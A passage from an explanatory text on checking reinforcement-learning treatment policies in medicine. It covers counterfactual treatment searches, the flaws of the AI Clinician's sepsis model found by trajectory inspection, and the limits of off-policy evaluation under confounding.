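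For real patients, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a clinical trial that compared hypnotherapy with cognitive behavioural therapy for mild to moderate depression. They studied the 73 patients who had attended at least 10 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. At each weekly session, the patient filled in a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, and the researchers grouped the scores into five levels of severity. The theme of the session counted as the treatment. There were eleven themes, such as cognitive restructuring, in which patients examine and test their automatic thoughts, and behavioural activation, which concentrates on pleasant activities and daily structure. The reward for each session ranged from 1 at the most severe level to 5 at the mildest.

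With three changes allowed, the gain was modest for most patients and above 3 percent for a fifth of all patients. A patient who spent 20 sessions at the middle level would have a total reward of 60, so a 3 percent gain is roughly equal to being one level milder in two of those sessions. A one-point change on the questionnaire can move a patient between levels.

The algorithm's changes to one patient's treatment improved the average counterfactual outcome by 9.5 percent. They clustered at three sessions, the first when the patient's depression had begun to worsen again after a period of recovery. Most of them replaced cognitive restructuring with behavioural activation. Tsirtsis and colleagues showed these results to one of the clinical psychology researchers behind the trial. She found the substitution sensible because restructuring is very hard with severely depressed patients, and therapists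 often use behavioural activation instead.

That is one expert's opinion of one recommendation, and it supports a general rule about severe depression more than it supports the claim that this patient would have improved, because the therapist may have had reasons for the original choice that are not in the data. Tsirtsis and colleagues left a study involving the therapists themselves to future work.

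They suggest that the small gains mean most therapists had chosen almost optimally. Sparse data could also explain the small gains. The records contain fewer than 1,400 moves from one session to the next, and the model has 55 combinations of severity and theme, an average of about 25 moves for each. To fill the gaps, the researchers assumed in advance that severity usually stays the same or shifts by one level. This assumption makes rarely used themes look alike, so swapping one for another achieves little in the model.

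### Searching over continuous doses

Session themes are discrete, but vital signs and drug doses vary continuously. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, extended the search to continuous patient states and ran it on real critical-care data. In their model, a patient's recorded response determines the noise exactly, so each alternative treatment sequence produces a single path. A plot of that path would look more certain than a plot of many simulated paths, but only because of the choice of model. They prove that finding the best sequence is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case, but report that their own search is efficient in practice.

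Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, made the doses continuous as well. Counting changed steps is of little use when every dose can shift slightly, so they measure the distance between two treatment sequences as

D = Σ |a(t) − a′(t)| / (|a(t)| + δ),

where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The goal is the smallest distance that still gives a higher total reward than the record. In practice, the computer learns a dosing policy that trades reward against distance, then runs it several times from the recorded starting point.

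One example is an hour of insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, with a dose every three minutes. Time in the target range earns reward, and glucose below 70 or above 180 milligrams per decilitre incurs a penalty. The recorded hour scores 12.8. The best of three alternatives scores 13.7 at a distance of 1.13, and it also meets a requirement to give exactly 0.03 units of insulin whenever glucose is below 100. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that another of the three scores lower than the recorded hour.

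An hour is a short time to judge the effect of insulin. Dong and colleagues themselves point out that a dose takes time to act and keeps acting for an extended period. An extra dose near the end of the hour could therefore look harmless in the plot but cause low blood sugar after it ends.

The method uses no causal model, so its paths are rollouts, and a better score may come from luck as well as from better dosing. Dong and colleagues also counted a test as successful if any one of ten paths beat the record, which made success by luck more likely. In their second test problem, a game about landing a spacecraft, they reran the policy that had produced the recorded landings, without training it to improve on them. This found a better path for 61 percent of the records in one setting and 50 percent in another. The new method raised those figures to 81 and 82 percent, so most of its successes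 would have been available without the search.

The diabetes tests used a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, with 18 test records in each setting. They measured how often the method found higher-scoring paths and how far it had to change the doses, without involving any clinicians.

### The smallest change that works under the worst model

A search based on Gumbel-max relies on one causal model among many that fit the data. Lally and colleagues' paper on combined statistical and causal uncertainty addresses this with a "minimal robust intervention". The user sets a target for the total reward. For each number of changes k, the algorithm finds the policy with the highest expected reward under the least favourable model compatible with the data and the paper's assumptions. It then reports the smallest k for which this reward reaches the target.

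This answer is cautious and may include more changes than necessary, because the set of models it allows for includes some combinations of probabilities that no single causal model could produce. Gumbel-max tends to give too few changes, as it often did in Lally and colleagues' tests, particularly in the aircraft problem and in GridWorld with reliable moves.

Lally and colleagues' medical example is a sepsis simulator. Heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose can each be low, normal or high, and a patient with at least three abnormal values dies. The policy can switch antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation on or off. They plotted what happens to one simulated patient, whose recorded course ended in catastrophe, as the number of allowed treatment changes rises.

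One plot shows the share of paths recovered, in treatment or dead at each step. Recoveries rise and deaths fall as k, the number of treatment changes allowed, increases. A more detailed figure draws 200 simulated paths for every k, with a row for each vital sign and each treatment. The recorded path is black, and the simulated paths are blue, with red marking steps where the treatment differs from the record. With no changes allowed, the simulated paths follow the recorded treatments and the patient deteriorates as in the record. With more changes, more of the 200 paths return to the normal range.

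Both figures use an unfavourable model, but they show only one simulated patient. The simulator's true probabilities are also known, which is never the case in a hospital. The experiments tested whether the method computes valid limits and finds small sets of changes, but did not test whether clinicians understand the figures or benefit from them.

### Why the changed step may not be a mistake

According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), one advantage of counterfactual explanations is that their causal framing helps users assign blame. In a review of a patient's death, this is also a risk. Tsirtsis and colleagues caution that their own results do not suggest medical malpractice.

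The main reason is hindsight. Suppose drug A cures 90 percent of patients and causes a dangerous reaction in the other 10 percent. Drug B cures 70 percent and leaves 30 percent infected, but never causes the reaction. If only a cure counts as success, A is the better choice. Now suppose one patient gets A and has the reaction.

A conditioned counterfactual assumes that the patient would react to A again, so repeating A gives him no chance of a cure. Under Gumbel-max, B would have cured him with a probability of about one half, so the search switches him to B and marks that step as changed. His doctor was still right to choose A, because nobody could have known beforehand that he would react. A hospital that learned from the plot to prefer B would cure 70 percent of its patients instead of 90 percent.

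Tsirtsis and colleagues make the same point about their synthetic data, where even a sequence chosen by an optimal policy can be suboptimal in retrospect. The search uses more hindsight over a longer record, because it chooses whether to change the treatment on day one using information about the patient's luck on day three, inferred from what happened then.

The marked step, which a reader might take for "the mistake", also depends on whether the aim is to avoid disaster or to succeed. In one GridWorld example, the recorded path ends in a fire. With one change allowed, Lally and colleagues' method alters the second move and sends the program back towards the start. Most simulated paths then avoid the fire, but none reach the goal. With two changes allowed, the method instead alters the move that led into the fire, and over 60 percent of paths reach the goal.

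A changed step can still be a cause in one sense. Lally and colleagues relate their method to a standard definition, under which a set of actions caused an outcome if changing only those actions would have changed the outcome, and changing only some of them would not have. Giving drug A caused the reaction by this definition. Whether it was a mistake depends on what the doctor could have known at the time, which the definition does not include.

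### How a search exploits errors in the model

Hindsight would be a problem even with a perfect model. When the model is imperfect, a search also tends to select treatments whose benefit the model overestimates, because they look like improvements.

If a state has 24 alternative treatments, each recorded six times and each with a true survival rate of 60 percent, there is a 68 percent chance that at least one will show six survivors out of six. A search for a better outcome will choose such a treatment. For a record of 18 steps with 25 possible treatments at each step, as in the AI Clinician's data, more than 11 million sequences differ from the recorded one in at most three steps, so the search can find many such chance results.

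The therapy demonstration has some protection against this, since Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded any theme that no therapist had used at that level of severity. But a single use is enough for a theme to be allowed. If a theme was tried once at the middle level and the patient improved, their formula estimates the chance of improvement at about 50 percent. They also estimated the model from the same 73 patients whose records they then searched, so a chance success in one record could make its theme look better for the other patients.

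Worst-case search is the best available reply to this objection. Suppose six of six patients survive on a rare treatment and 112 of 160 survive on a common one. The 95 percent confidence intervals for survival start at about 54 percent for the rare treatment and 62 percent for the common one. A search using only the observed rates, 100 and 70 percent, ranks the rare treatment higher, whereas a worst-case search uses the lower bounds and ranks the common one higher. Lally and colleagues use such intervals at a higher confidence level.

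However, the intervals account for sampling error but not for every way a model can be wrong. Lally and colleagues assume the list of possible transitions is known, which is true in a simulator but not in a hospital. The intervals also do not correct for confounding.

Dose constraints also help, by removing some decisions from the search. Dong and colleagues' rule for glucose below 100 stops the algorithm from finding an apparent improvement by giving an unusual dose to a patient whose blood sugar is already falling. In the diabetes tests, the constrained search found better paths about as often as the unconstrained one. The rule gives no protection at higher glucose levels, where the search can still exploit the model's errors.

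### Few changes can be large changes

A limit of k changes can suggest that the alternative is closer to what the doctors did than it is, because it restricts only the number of changed steps, not how drastic each change is. In Lally and colleagues' sepsis simulator, one action sets all three treatments together, so a single change could stop antibiotics, start a vasopressor and put the patient on a ventilator.

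Measuring the size of dose changes solves only part of this. In the insulin example, a distance of 1.13 could mean that all 20 doses changed by about 6 percent, or that one dose more than doubled while the others stayed the same. The formula also measures relative changes, so going from 0.03 to 0.06 units of insulin counts about as much as going from 3 to 6, although only the larger step is likely to worry a doctor.

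Keeping the other treatments fixed can also be unrealistic. If an early change makes the simulated patient recover, doctors would reduce treatment. A search that has used all its allowed changes must keep giving the recorded drugs to a patient who may no longer need them. The resulting plan differs little from the recorded treatments, but no clinician would have followed it.

Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, raise a similar objection to explanations of classifiers, programs that assign a label to a recording such as a heart trace. Methods for producing these explanations look for the smallest edit that changes the label, often without considering how a change at one moment would affect the next. Chukwu and colleagues tested four such methods on four datasets and found that small amounts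 of random noise could undo the result. This is a reason to check whether a suggested treatment change still works when a dose or measurement is slightly off, although their experiment did not involve treatment policies.

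## Chart review: comparing simulated trajectories with the medical record

A search for better treatments tends to select ones that look good because the model is wrong. Surprisingly good simulated outcomes may therefore reveal the model's errors, so a clinician should read those patients' notes first. Ji and colleagues call this trajectory inspection. They pick out patients for whom the model recommends or predicts something surprising, plot the simulated trajectories beside the recorded course, and compare both with the clinical notes. When something looks wrong, they check the whole dataset to see how common it is and what causes it.

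The paper applies the method to its own replication of the AI Clinician, built from 20,090 intensive-care admissions. It presents only two patients, but following up the questions they raised revealed faults in the model as a whole.

### Two rules for choosing patients

One rule is meant to find cases where the policy recommends surprisingly aggressive treatment. Ji and colleagues took the 15 states in which doctors had given the recommended treatment at most 1 percent of the time and compared the recommended doses with the usual ones. They chose a state in which most readings were normal but the white blood cell count was slightly raised. Then they found a patient who had passed through this state and received the usual care, and started five rollouts from that moment.

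The other rule is meant to find surprisingly good outcomes. For every patient in the test data, which was not used to train the model, they ran five rollouts from the first recorded state and compared the average reward with the patient's actual reward. They then averaged these differences over all patients with the same starting state and examined the states with the largest gaps.

Even an accurate model would produce cases that meet this second rule. Suppose 1,000 patients each have an 80 percent chance of survival, and the model's estimate is exactly right. About 200 of them would die, and for about 66 of those, all five rollouts would end in survival by luck. A patient who died but has five green markers is a good candidate for review, but the mismatch alone does not show that the model is wrong.

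### A woman recovering from heart surgery

The first patient had come to hospital with chest pain and shortness of breath, and surgeons had performed a coronary bypass. She went to intensive care the same day for routine postoperative care. About 8 hours into her stay, doctors started fluids and vasopressors. Signs of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) appear in the radiology notes at around 12 hours. By 20 hours, when the rollouts begin, the doctors had greatly reduced or stopped both treatments. She was soon awake and breathing without a ventilator. They gave her diuretics to remove excess fluid, and she went home on the fifth day after surgery.

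At 20 hours, the policy would have restarted both treatments, giving 848 millilitres of fluid and a vasopressor. Clinicians most often gave patients in the same state 30 millilitres and no vasopressor. Ji and colleagues could find no clear reason to support her blood pressure, and they judged that the extra fluid would probably have increased her risk of pulmonary oedema.

The rollouts also looked wrong. In two of the five, she leaves intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor, and in most she leaves while still on it. Doctors would normally wean a patient off the drug and watch her for a while before discharging her from intensive care. Her simulated blood pressure barely changes after the first dose, although vasopressors act within half an hour and her real blood pressure had risen after an earlier dose. In one rollout, she receives 0.675 micrograms per kilogram per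 minute between hours 32 and 36, about five times the dose that first looked too high, and her blood pressure does not rise until hours 40 to 44.

Ji and colleagues found the problems by looking at how the simulated patient reached her good outcome. The outcome markers alone would have raised little suspicion, since the real patient also recovered.

### A man with lung cancer

The second patient had collapsed, and his doctors first suspected his heart or lungs. They ruled out a heart attack. Chest imaging showed a large amount of fluid around his right lung and a mass in the lower lobe. The mass was stage IIIA lung cancer, which had probably caused both the collapse and a pneumonia behind the blocked airway. Doctors drained more than a litre of fluid through a chest tube, and he improved quickly. In intensive care, they continued antibiotics and vasopressors, and began reducing the vasopressors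 after 44 hours.

His record in the model ends while he is still alive. Twelve days later, he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment, partly because the chemotherapy he needed would have been very hard on him. He died shortly afterwards.

All five rollouts end in 90-day survival. Two stop after four hours and a third after 12, although the average stay in intensive care is 3.3 days. The policy would have given him only limited fluid and vasopressor. Ji and colleagues concluded that this could hardly have saved him, because he died of irreversible lung damage from cancer and pneumonia. Survival would have required aggressive chemotherapy, antibiotics and careful support of his circulation. The policy's 25 actions do not include chemotherapy.

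The notes show that the prediction was wrong for this man, but it may still have been right for his state as a whole. A rollout describes the average patient in a cluster, and most of the other patients in his cluster may have had no cancer and a good chance of recovery. Adding the missing Elixhauser index of existing illnesses would help only if it changed the clusters. Because the index would be one of 48 variables, patients with and without cancer might still be grouped together.

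His death also depended on a decision he and his doctors made to stop trying to prolong his life, and the model does not represent that decision. The AI Clinician's developers tried to exclude patients on comfort care, which aims to relieve suffering instead. They removed patients who had received vasopressors, were off them when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours of that point. This man's decision came much later, so he stayed in the data, and the model counts his death as a treatment failure worth −100.

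### Why simulated stays end early

To find out whether the policy was causing the early endings, Ji and colleagues ran rollouts under the doctors' policy. If the transition model were accurate, the lengths of these simulated stays would be distributed much like the real ones. The real lengths form a bell shape, with many stays running past the limit of the record, but in the simulation the shortest stays are the most common and longer ones are steadily rarer. The early endings therefore come from the transition model.

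The AI Clinician's code cuts every record at 20 steps, or 80 hours. If the patient is still in intensive care at that point, the code adds a final transition straight to 90-day survival or death. In the table of transition counts, this looks the same as a real departure from intensive care.

The table also doesn't track the time step, so it applies the same probability of ending at every step. Suppose, as an invented example, that a critical state occurs 1,000 times in the data, 100 of them at the 20th step. Of the 900 earlier occurrences, 27 lead to the end of the stay, which is 3 percent. All 100 at the 20th step lead to a final outcome because the record stops there. The table therefore shows 127 endings in 1,000, or nearly 13 percent, and a rollout uses this rate from the first step. A simulated patient who stays in this state has about an even chance of reaching an outcome marker within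 five steps, compared with 14 percent at the true rate of 3 percent per step.

An early green marker may therefore partly reflect patients who were still very ill when their records stopped but were alive three months later. The plot makes it look as if the patient got better and left within hours.

The AI Clinician's developers had checked their transition model by comparing average trajectory lengths, but Ji and colleagues point out that this mismatch is harder to see in an average than in the full distribution. In *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024), the public benchmark with 716 states based on the AI Clinician's design, even the averages differ. Under the doctors' estimated policy, simulated stays last 9.22 steps on average, against 13.27 in the data, yet simulated survival is 78 percent, against 77 in the data. The short stays fit the bias that Ji and colleagues describe,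 though other changes to the model may contribute. A model can thus predict about the right number of deaths and still badly misrepresent the course of illness, which is what a trajectory plot displays.

### Leaving intensive care on vasopressors

Implausible departures like the first patient's were common. Ji and colleagues counted how often stays that end in survival include a vasopressor in the final step. They defined a large dose as one in the upper half of all non-zero doses.

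| Stays that end in 90-day survival | Any vasopressor in the final step | Large dose in the final step |
|---|---|---|
| Training stays that end with discharge | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Training stays cut off at 20 steps | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Rollouts under the learned policy | 52.8% | 31.2% |

Even the 4.9 percent probably overstates how often patients leave while on a vasopressor. The model records the highest dose in each four-hour step, so a patient who needs the drug briefly at the start of a step and is stable for the rest still counts as receiving it. The model can then learn that a patient on a vasopressor may be ready to leave. Cutting off long stays adds to this, since some of those patients were still on treatment when their records stopped. But only about a tenth of the survivors in that group were on a vasopressor, so the cut-off alone cannot explain a figure above 50 percent.

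Much of the remaining gap could come from the policy. It prescribes vasopressors far more often than doctors did, so more of its simulated stays would end with the patient on them even if the stays ended at random times. The reward doesn't discourage this, because it depends only on survival at 90 days and not on whether the patient is weaned off vasopressors before the stay ends. Repeating the count on rollouts under the doctors' policy would separate the policy's effect from the transition model's, but Ji and colleagues report it only for the learned policy.

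### Six survivors out of six

The policy recommends an unusual dose in the first patient's state based on very few cases. In the training data, six patients in that state received this dose, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 148 (92 percent) survived. The model does not account for sample size, so it ranks the unusual dose above the usual treatment.

If the rare treatment had exactly the same survival rate as the usual one, the chance of six survivors out of six would be

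(148/161)⁶ ≈ 0.60.

Even if the rare treatment had no benefit, the result that made it look better, survival of all six patients, would therefore occur about 60 percent of the time. The same result could also occur if the treatment did considerable harm. If only 80 percent of patients survived on it, all six would still survive about one time in four.

Ji and colleagues then looked at the 100 states in which doctors had chosen the recommended treatment least often. The recommended treatment was observed an average of 6.4 times per state, and the usual treatment 154.5 times. These states account for 26 percent of all transitions in the training data. In 99 of them, the usual treatment included no vasopressor. The policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 states, and the dose was large in 49.

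Small samples may explain this preference without any medical reason. Of the 25 treatments, 20 include a vasopressor. If the usual treatment in a state has none, 20 of the 24 alternatives include one, and 10 include a large dose. A policy that picked an alternative at random would recommend vasopressors in about 83 of 100 such states and large doses in about 42, close to the 87 and 49 that Ji and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because many alternatives are too rare to pass the cut-off of five cases, but it suggests that chance could produce most of the pattern.

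Raising the cut-off is an obvious remedy, and Choudhary and colleagues raised it to 20 in their benchmark. If a policy chooses a treatment below the cut-off, the simulated patient gets the average result of the more common treatments in that state, so a search gains nothing from a few lucky cases. The larger cut-off reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because with a true survival rate of 92 percent, all 20 of 20 patients would still survive nearly one time in five. The best policy in the benchmark still reaches 88 percent survival, ten points above the doctors' policy, but that figure comes from the same model in which the search found the policy. Choudhary and colleagues say that nobody should use the benchmark to guide treatment.

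### Blood pressure that does not respond

Ji and colleagues traced the early endings and the high doses to likely causes, but they did not settle why the blood pressure stayed flat. They suggest that the model may not represent the response to the drug accurately. Another possible explanation, inferred from the plot's design and not reported in the paper, is that the cluster medians hide a response. The clusters depend on 47 variables, so a simulated dose may move the patient between two clusters that differ in kidney function or oxygen level but have nearly the same median blood pressure. The line would then stay flat even if individual patients who made this move had a clear rise. Readers can partly check for this in the plot, because if the patient's actual readings show a rise that the solid black line does not, the clustering has hidden it.

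The way doctors use vasopressors could also flatten the line. They give the drug when blood pressure is falling and adjust the dose to keep the pressure steady, so in the records a dose may often be followed by an unchanged reading, even though the pressure would have dropped without the drug. A table of counts from these records would show vasopressors having little effect on blood pressure.

Later work on similar records found that treatment data improve predictions surprisingly little. In *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) used data from 33,779 patients to train neural networks to predict how the severity of sepsis would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Networks that used both the patient's condition and the doses doctors gave in the following hours were about as accurate as those that used the condition alone. Replacing the true doses with zeros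 or randomly shuffled doses changed the typical error by at most a tenth of a standard deviation.

Park and colleagues suggest that doctors' doses may vary too little among similar patients to produce measurable differences in outcome, though they accept that their networks may have missed a real effect. Their results are preliminary, and their networks work quite differently from the AI Clinician's table. But if the records contain little information about what each dose does, clearer plots would not recover a realistic drug response, and many of the differences that a policy relies on could be noise.

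### The earlier test on synthetic patients

Oberst and Sontag had proposed this kind of review in 2019, using conditioned counterfactuals instead of rollouts. They tested the idea on 1,000 synthetic patients, so they could run the policy in the simulator to see how well it actually worked.

Oberst and Sontag set up the test so that the policy would fail. The simulated doctor who produced the records had full information about each patient and chose the best treatment 95 percent of the time. They then hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes, and learned a policy from the remaining data. This policy did better than the doctor according to standard estimates from the records, but worse in the simulator.

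To find cases worth reviewing, they sorted patients by recorded outcome (death, discharge or neither) and by the most common outcome across five counterfactual trajectories. For 10 percent of patients, the record ended in death but the most common counterfactual outcome was discharge. They plotted the trajectories for one of these patients. The policy stops all treatment while his glucose is dangerously low, and all five paths then end in a quick discharge.

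In the simulator, a patient can leave only when all four vital signs are normal and treatment has stopped. Because glucose problems are fairly rare and the model has no glucose variable, it learned that a patient whose other three signs are normal will usually go home once treatment stops. The recorded glucose line serves the same purpose here as the medical notes, because it shows the abnormal glucose that makes the predicted recovery impossible.

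In the lung cancer case, too, the good outcome depends on leaving out a serious condition. But Oberst and Sontag knew where to look because they had hidden the glucose themselves, whereas someone reading real notes has to work out which of many missing facts matters. The test shows that a plot can expose this kind of flaw, but it doesn't measure how often a clinician would notice it.

Ji and colleagues chose rollouts because they are simpler to apply. A rollout can show a better outcome than the record by chance, so a reviewer should not reject a model because of one such path. The evidence against the model is stronger when all the paths conflict with the notes, as they did for the man with lung cancer.

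### Reviewing rules and real events

Reading the notes for a policy with 750 states would take a great deal of time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, made the policy small enough to review. They used records of 15,653 intensive-care stays with episodes of low blood pressure and looked for situations in which doctors had treated similar patients differently. This reduced 102,844 moments in the training data to 19 "decision regions". In each region, the policy chooses between no treatment, fluids, vasopressors and both. Everywhere else, it follows what doctors normally do.

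A treatment counts as an option only if at least 20 very similar patients received it, so the policy could not have chosen one that only six such patients received. Clinicians can look at a chart of all 19 recommendations, the typical patient in each region, and the average change after each treatment. In response to their comments, the researchers added variables and restricted the model to patients with a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg.

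The review found some recommendations that seemed sensible and others that did not. In one region where blood pressure was only borderline low, doctors tended to give vasopressors, but two of the three versions of the policy recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues thought this reasonable because the patients' other readings were not worrying. In another region, the patients had already received a lot of fluid and needed extra oxygen, but the policy still recommended more fluid along with a vasopressor. Doctors may have held back for fear of fluid entering the lungs, the same danger Ji and colleagues saw for the woman after heart surgery. For the patients with the lowest blood pressure, two versions recommended no treatment, perhaps because most such patients did badly whatever treatment they received.

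A rule for a whole region is quicker to review than a set of individual paths, but it omits details about individual patients. An average over a region would not show that one man had lung cancer, so a clinician might approve the rule but object to applying it to him. The policy also leaves out doses, so reviewing it could not have revealed a problem like the 848 millilitres.

A clinician can also review the real events behind an estimate. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, measure how much the estimated value of a policy changes when they remove one recorded transition:

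influence of transition j = (value without j) − (value with all the data).

Experts then review the most influential transitions and judge whether they are typical or come from an error or an unusual patient. If an influential transition is misleading, the researchers can remove it and recompute the value, limit the result to patients it does not affect, or declare the estimate unreliable. If an influential transition leads to a situation in which no similar patient ever received the policy's next treatment, the data cannot support an estimate, and researchers can detect this without an expert.

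This makes the reviewer's task easier, because the notes can show whether a recorded event happened and why it might be unusual, but there are no notes on a simulated event. For the woman after heart surgery, a clinician would read the notes of the six patients who survived on the rare treatment. If they had received a vasopressor for a short-lived problem that she did not have, their survival would be poor evidence for giving it to her.

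### Why the notes can refute a path but cannot confirm it

A simulated trajectory under different treatment describes events that nobody observed, so the notes cannot confirm it. The notes may still contain a fact that makes the trajectory very unlikely, such as a diagnosis of a tumour, which fluids and vasopressors do not treat.

Suppose the man had only had pneumonia, and the rollouts had shown his blood pressure recovering over three days on a higher dose of vasopressor. A reviewer would probably have accepted that path, but might also have accepted one in which the higher dose caused a fatal arrhythmia, a known risk when doses change abruptly. Both paths would fit his notes, so the reviewer could not tell from them which was right.

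Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, make a similar argument about simulators that predict how a real process would respond to different actions. They prove that records of past decisions cannot certify such a simulator without further assumptions, such as no confounding, so they look for cases where the simulator is wrong. Their tests use only data. A clinician reading notes also uses medical knowledge, which is how Ji and colleagues could reject the man's predicted survival from a single record.

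Medical knowledge can also mislead. Oberst and Sontag point out that if a policy has learned something new about treatment, its recommendations should sometimes differ from doctors' decisions. A reviewer who rejected every unfamiliar recommendation would reject the discoveries along with the mistakes. The objection to the woman's rollouts is strongest where it rests on well-established facts, such as how quickly vasopressors act, and would be weaker if it rested only on the dose being unusual.

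The notes often leave out the reasons for a treatment as well. Zhang and colleagues read the progress notes of 50 patients whose doctors had disagreed with the team's learned policy. They found general plans, such as reducing the vasopressor "as tolerated", but no rationale for specific actions. A reviewer therefore cannot tell whether the doctor had information that the model lacked or simply made a worse choice. Other clinicians can only guess at the reason afterwards.

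The paper also provides limited evidence that trajectory inspection works as a review method. One of its four authors, Sanjat Kanjilal, is a physician, and the paper reports no independent second reading of the notes. The reviewers knew which paths came from the model and had chosen cases where they expected to find flaws. Ji and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as anecdotal and rely on the aggregate checks for their broader conclusions. They identify problems with the model but do not rebuild it to see whether the corrections produce a better policy.

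Two patients chosen for being extreme cannot show how often the model is wrong. To estimate that, clinicians would have to review a large random sample. If they read the notes of 30 random patients and found no implausible paths, the true rate of such paths could still be as high as about 10 percent, even if the clinicians never missed one.

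## Statistical tests and clinical trials of simulated outcomes

A patient's notes can refute a simulated path but cannot confirm one, and nobody has time to read them for thousands of patients. Statistical tests and trials can cover that many patients, but they differ considerably in what they can establish. Many never check the outcomes plotted for treatments the patient did not get. The table lists the tests and trials roughly from weakest to strongest.

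| Test | What researchers compare | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility rating | Simulated courses with clinicians' expectations | The courses resemble ones that clinicians find believable |
| Forecasting under usual care | Predictions with what happened next | The model predicts well while doctors treat as they do now |
| Off-policy evaluation | Reweighted outcomes of patients whose care matched the policy with the average outcome | The policy would do better on average, if there is no confounding and enough patients match |
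| Semi-synthetic benchmark | Predicted treatment effects with effects that researchers wrote into real records | The method can recover effects of that invented kind |
| Falsification | Predictions with limits that hold even under confounding | The simulator has not failed where researchers tested it |
| Randomised trial | Patients assigned to the policy with patients assigned to usual care | The policy helps on average |

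### Weighting the patients whose care matched the policy

The AI Clinician's estimated value of 84.5 came from off-policy evaluation, which relies on patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. The usual method, weighted importance sampling, gives patient i the weight

w(i) = Π π(a(t) | s(t)) / μ(a(t) | s(t)),

multiplying over every step of the stay. Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses the recorded treatment in that state, and μ(a | s) is the probability that doctors choose it. The policy's estimated value is then

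V = Σ w(i) × G(i) / Σ w(i),

where G(i) is the discounted reward that the patient actually earned.

Suppose doctors give a treatment to one in ten patients in some state, and the policy always gives it. Each patient who got the treatment counts ten times, to represent the nine who did not as well. For a patient who got anything else, π is zero at that step, so the ratio is also zero. The ratios are multiplied across steps, so a single disagreement with the policy removes the patient's whole stay from the estimate.

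Few stays match the policy at every step. If doctors match it at 30 percent of steps, the chance of matching at ten steps in a row is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006. Among the 20,090 admissions in Ji and colleagues' replication, the expected number of such matches is about 0.1. A two-step stay would match 9 percent of the time, so the estimate would be based mainly on patients who left or died early. This calculation treats the steps as independent. Matches probably cluster in stable patients who need little treatment at any step, so more stays would match throughout, but they would come from an unusual group.

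Researchers can soften the policy so that no weight is exactly zero. For example, the policy might pick its preferred treatment 99 percent of the time and split the other 1 percent among the 24 alternatives. One disagreement then makes the policy's probability of the recorded treatment about 2,400 times smaller than a match would, so the patient stays in the formula but contributes almost nothing.

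The effective sample size, (Σ w)² / Σ w², is a common way to express the loss. If one patient has a weight of 100 and 50 others each have a weight of 1, it is about 2.2. The estimate is then roughly as unstable as an average over two patients, although 51 contributed to it.

### The high score of a policy that gives no drugs

In 2019, Jeter and colleagues challenged the AI Clinician's results, partly because a policy of giving no drugs also got a high estimated value. Few intensive-care doctors would accept that policy, so a high score from the same method is weak evidence for the AI Clinician.

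The imaginary hospital from the discussion of confounding shows how this can happen even with plenty of patients. Doctors there treated 100 of 1,000 healthy patients and 900 of 1,000 sick ones. If the records leave out who was sick, every patient appears to have had a one-half probability of going untreated, so all 1,000 untreated patients get the same weight. Of these, 95 died. Off-policy evaluation therefore estimates that mortality would be 9.5 percent if no one were treated, compared with 23 percent under the doctors' own practice. The true mortality without treatment is 27.5 percent, which is worse than under the doctors' practice.

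The weighting formula is sound but can correct only for recorded factors, so recording sickness would fix the estimate. Each untreated sick patient would then count ten times, because only one in ten sick patients went untreated, and each untreated healthy patient would count 1.1 times. The weighted result would be exactly 27.5 percent.

Komorowski and colleagues replied the same year that a system with this bias would mostly recommend no treatment, which theirs did not. Not every learned policy can be defended this way. Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues trained a policy on 3,051 intensive-care admissions in Amsterdam to choose daily steroid doses for sepsis (*Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, 2023). In the test data, it recommended no steroids on 62 percent of days, while the doctors gave none on 52 percent.

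Bologheanu and colleagues used off-policy evaluation to compute a 95 percent lower limit on the policy's expected reward, and this limit was above the doctors' average. Mortality was also lower on days when the doctors' dose matched the policy's, 22.4 percent against 28.3 percent. But doctors tend to reserve steroids for patients in severe shock, so the days when both the doctors and the policy gave nothing probably include many milder cases. The researchers expected this prescribing pattern to push the policy towards giving no drug, and the lower limit accounts for chance but not for such confounding.

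The breakdown by recommendation fits this explanation. When the policy recommended no steroids, mortality was 25.9 percent on days when treatment matched the recommendation and 32.2 percent on days when it did not. When the policy recommended steroids, the rates were nearly the same, at 33.0 and 34.3 percent. Both rates for matching days are higher than the overall 22.4 percent, so the breakdown and the overall figure cannot cover the same days, and neither deserves much weight. Matching the policy on one day is also different from following it for a whole stay.

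### Why accurate forecasts are not enough

Off-policy evaluation scores a policy but does not assess individual simulated paths. Checking a simulator's predictions against what happens next is a more direct test of the simulator. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 studies, treats this kind of forecasting, estimating what would happen under other treatment, and evaluating a policy as three separate tasks. Success at forecasting does not imply success at the other two.

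In the imaginary hospital, a model that predicts a 9.5 percent death rate for untreated patients and 36.4 percent for treated ones would be exactly right as long as doctors kept choosing whom to treat in the same way. If the hospital stopped treating anyone, 27.5 percent of patients would die, but the model would still predict 9.5 percent. Checking the model against ordinary records could not reveal this problem, because the forecasts fail only once treatment changes.

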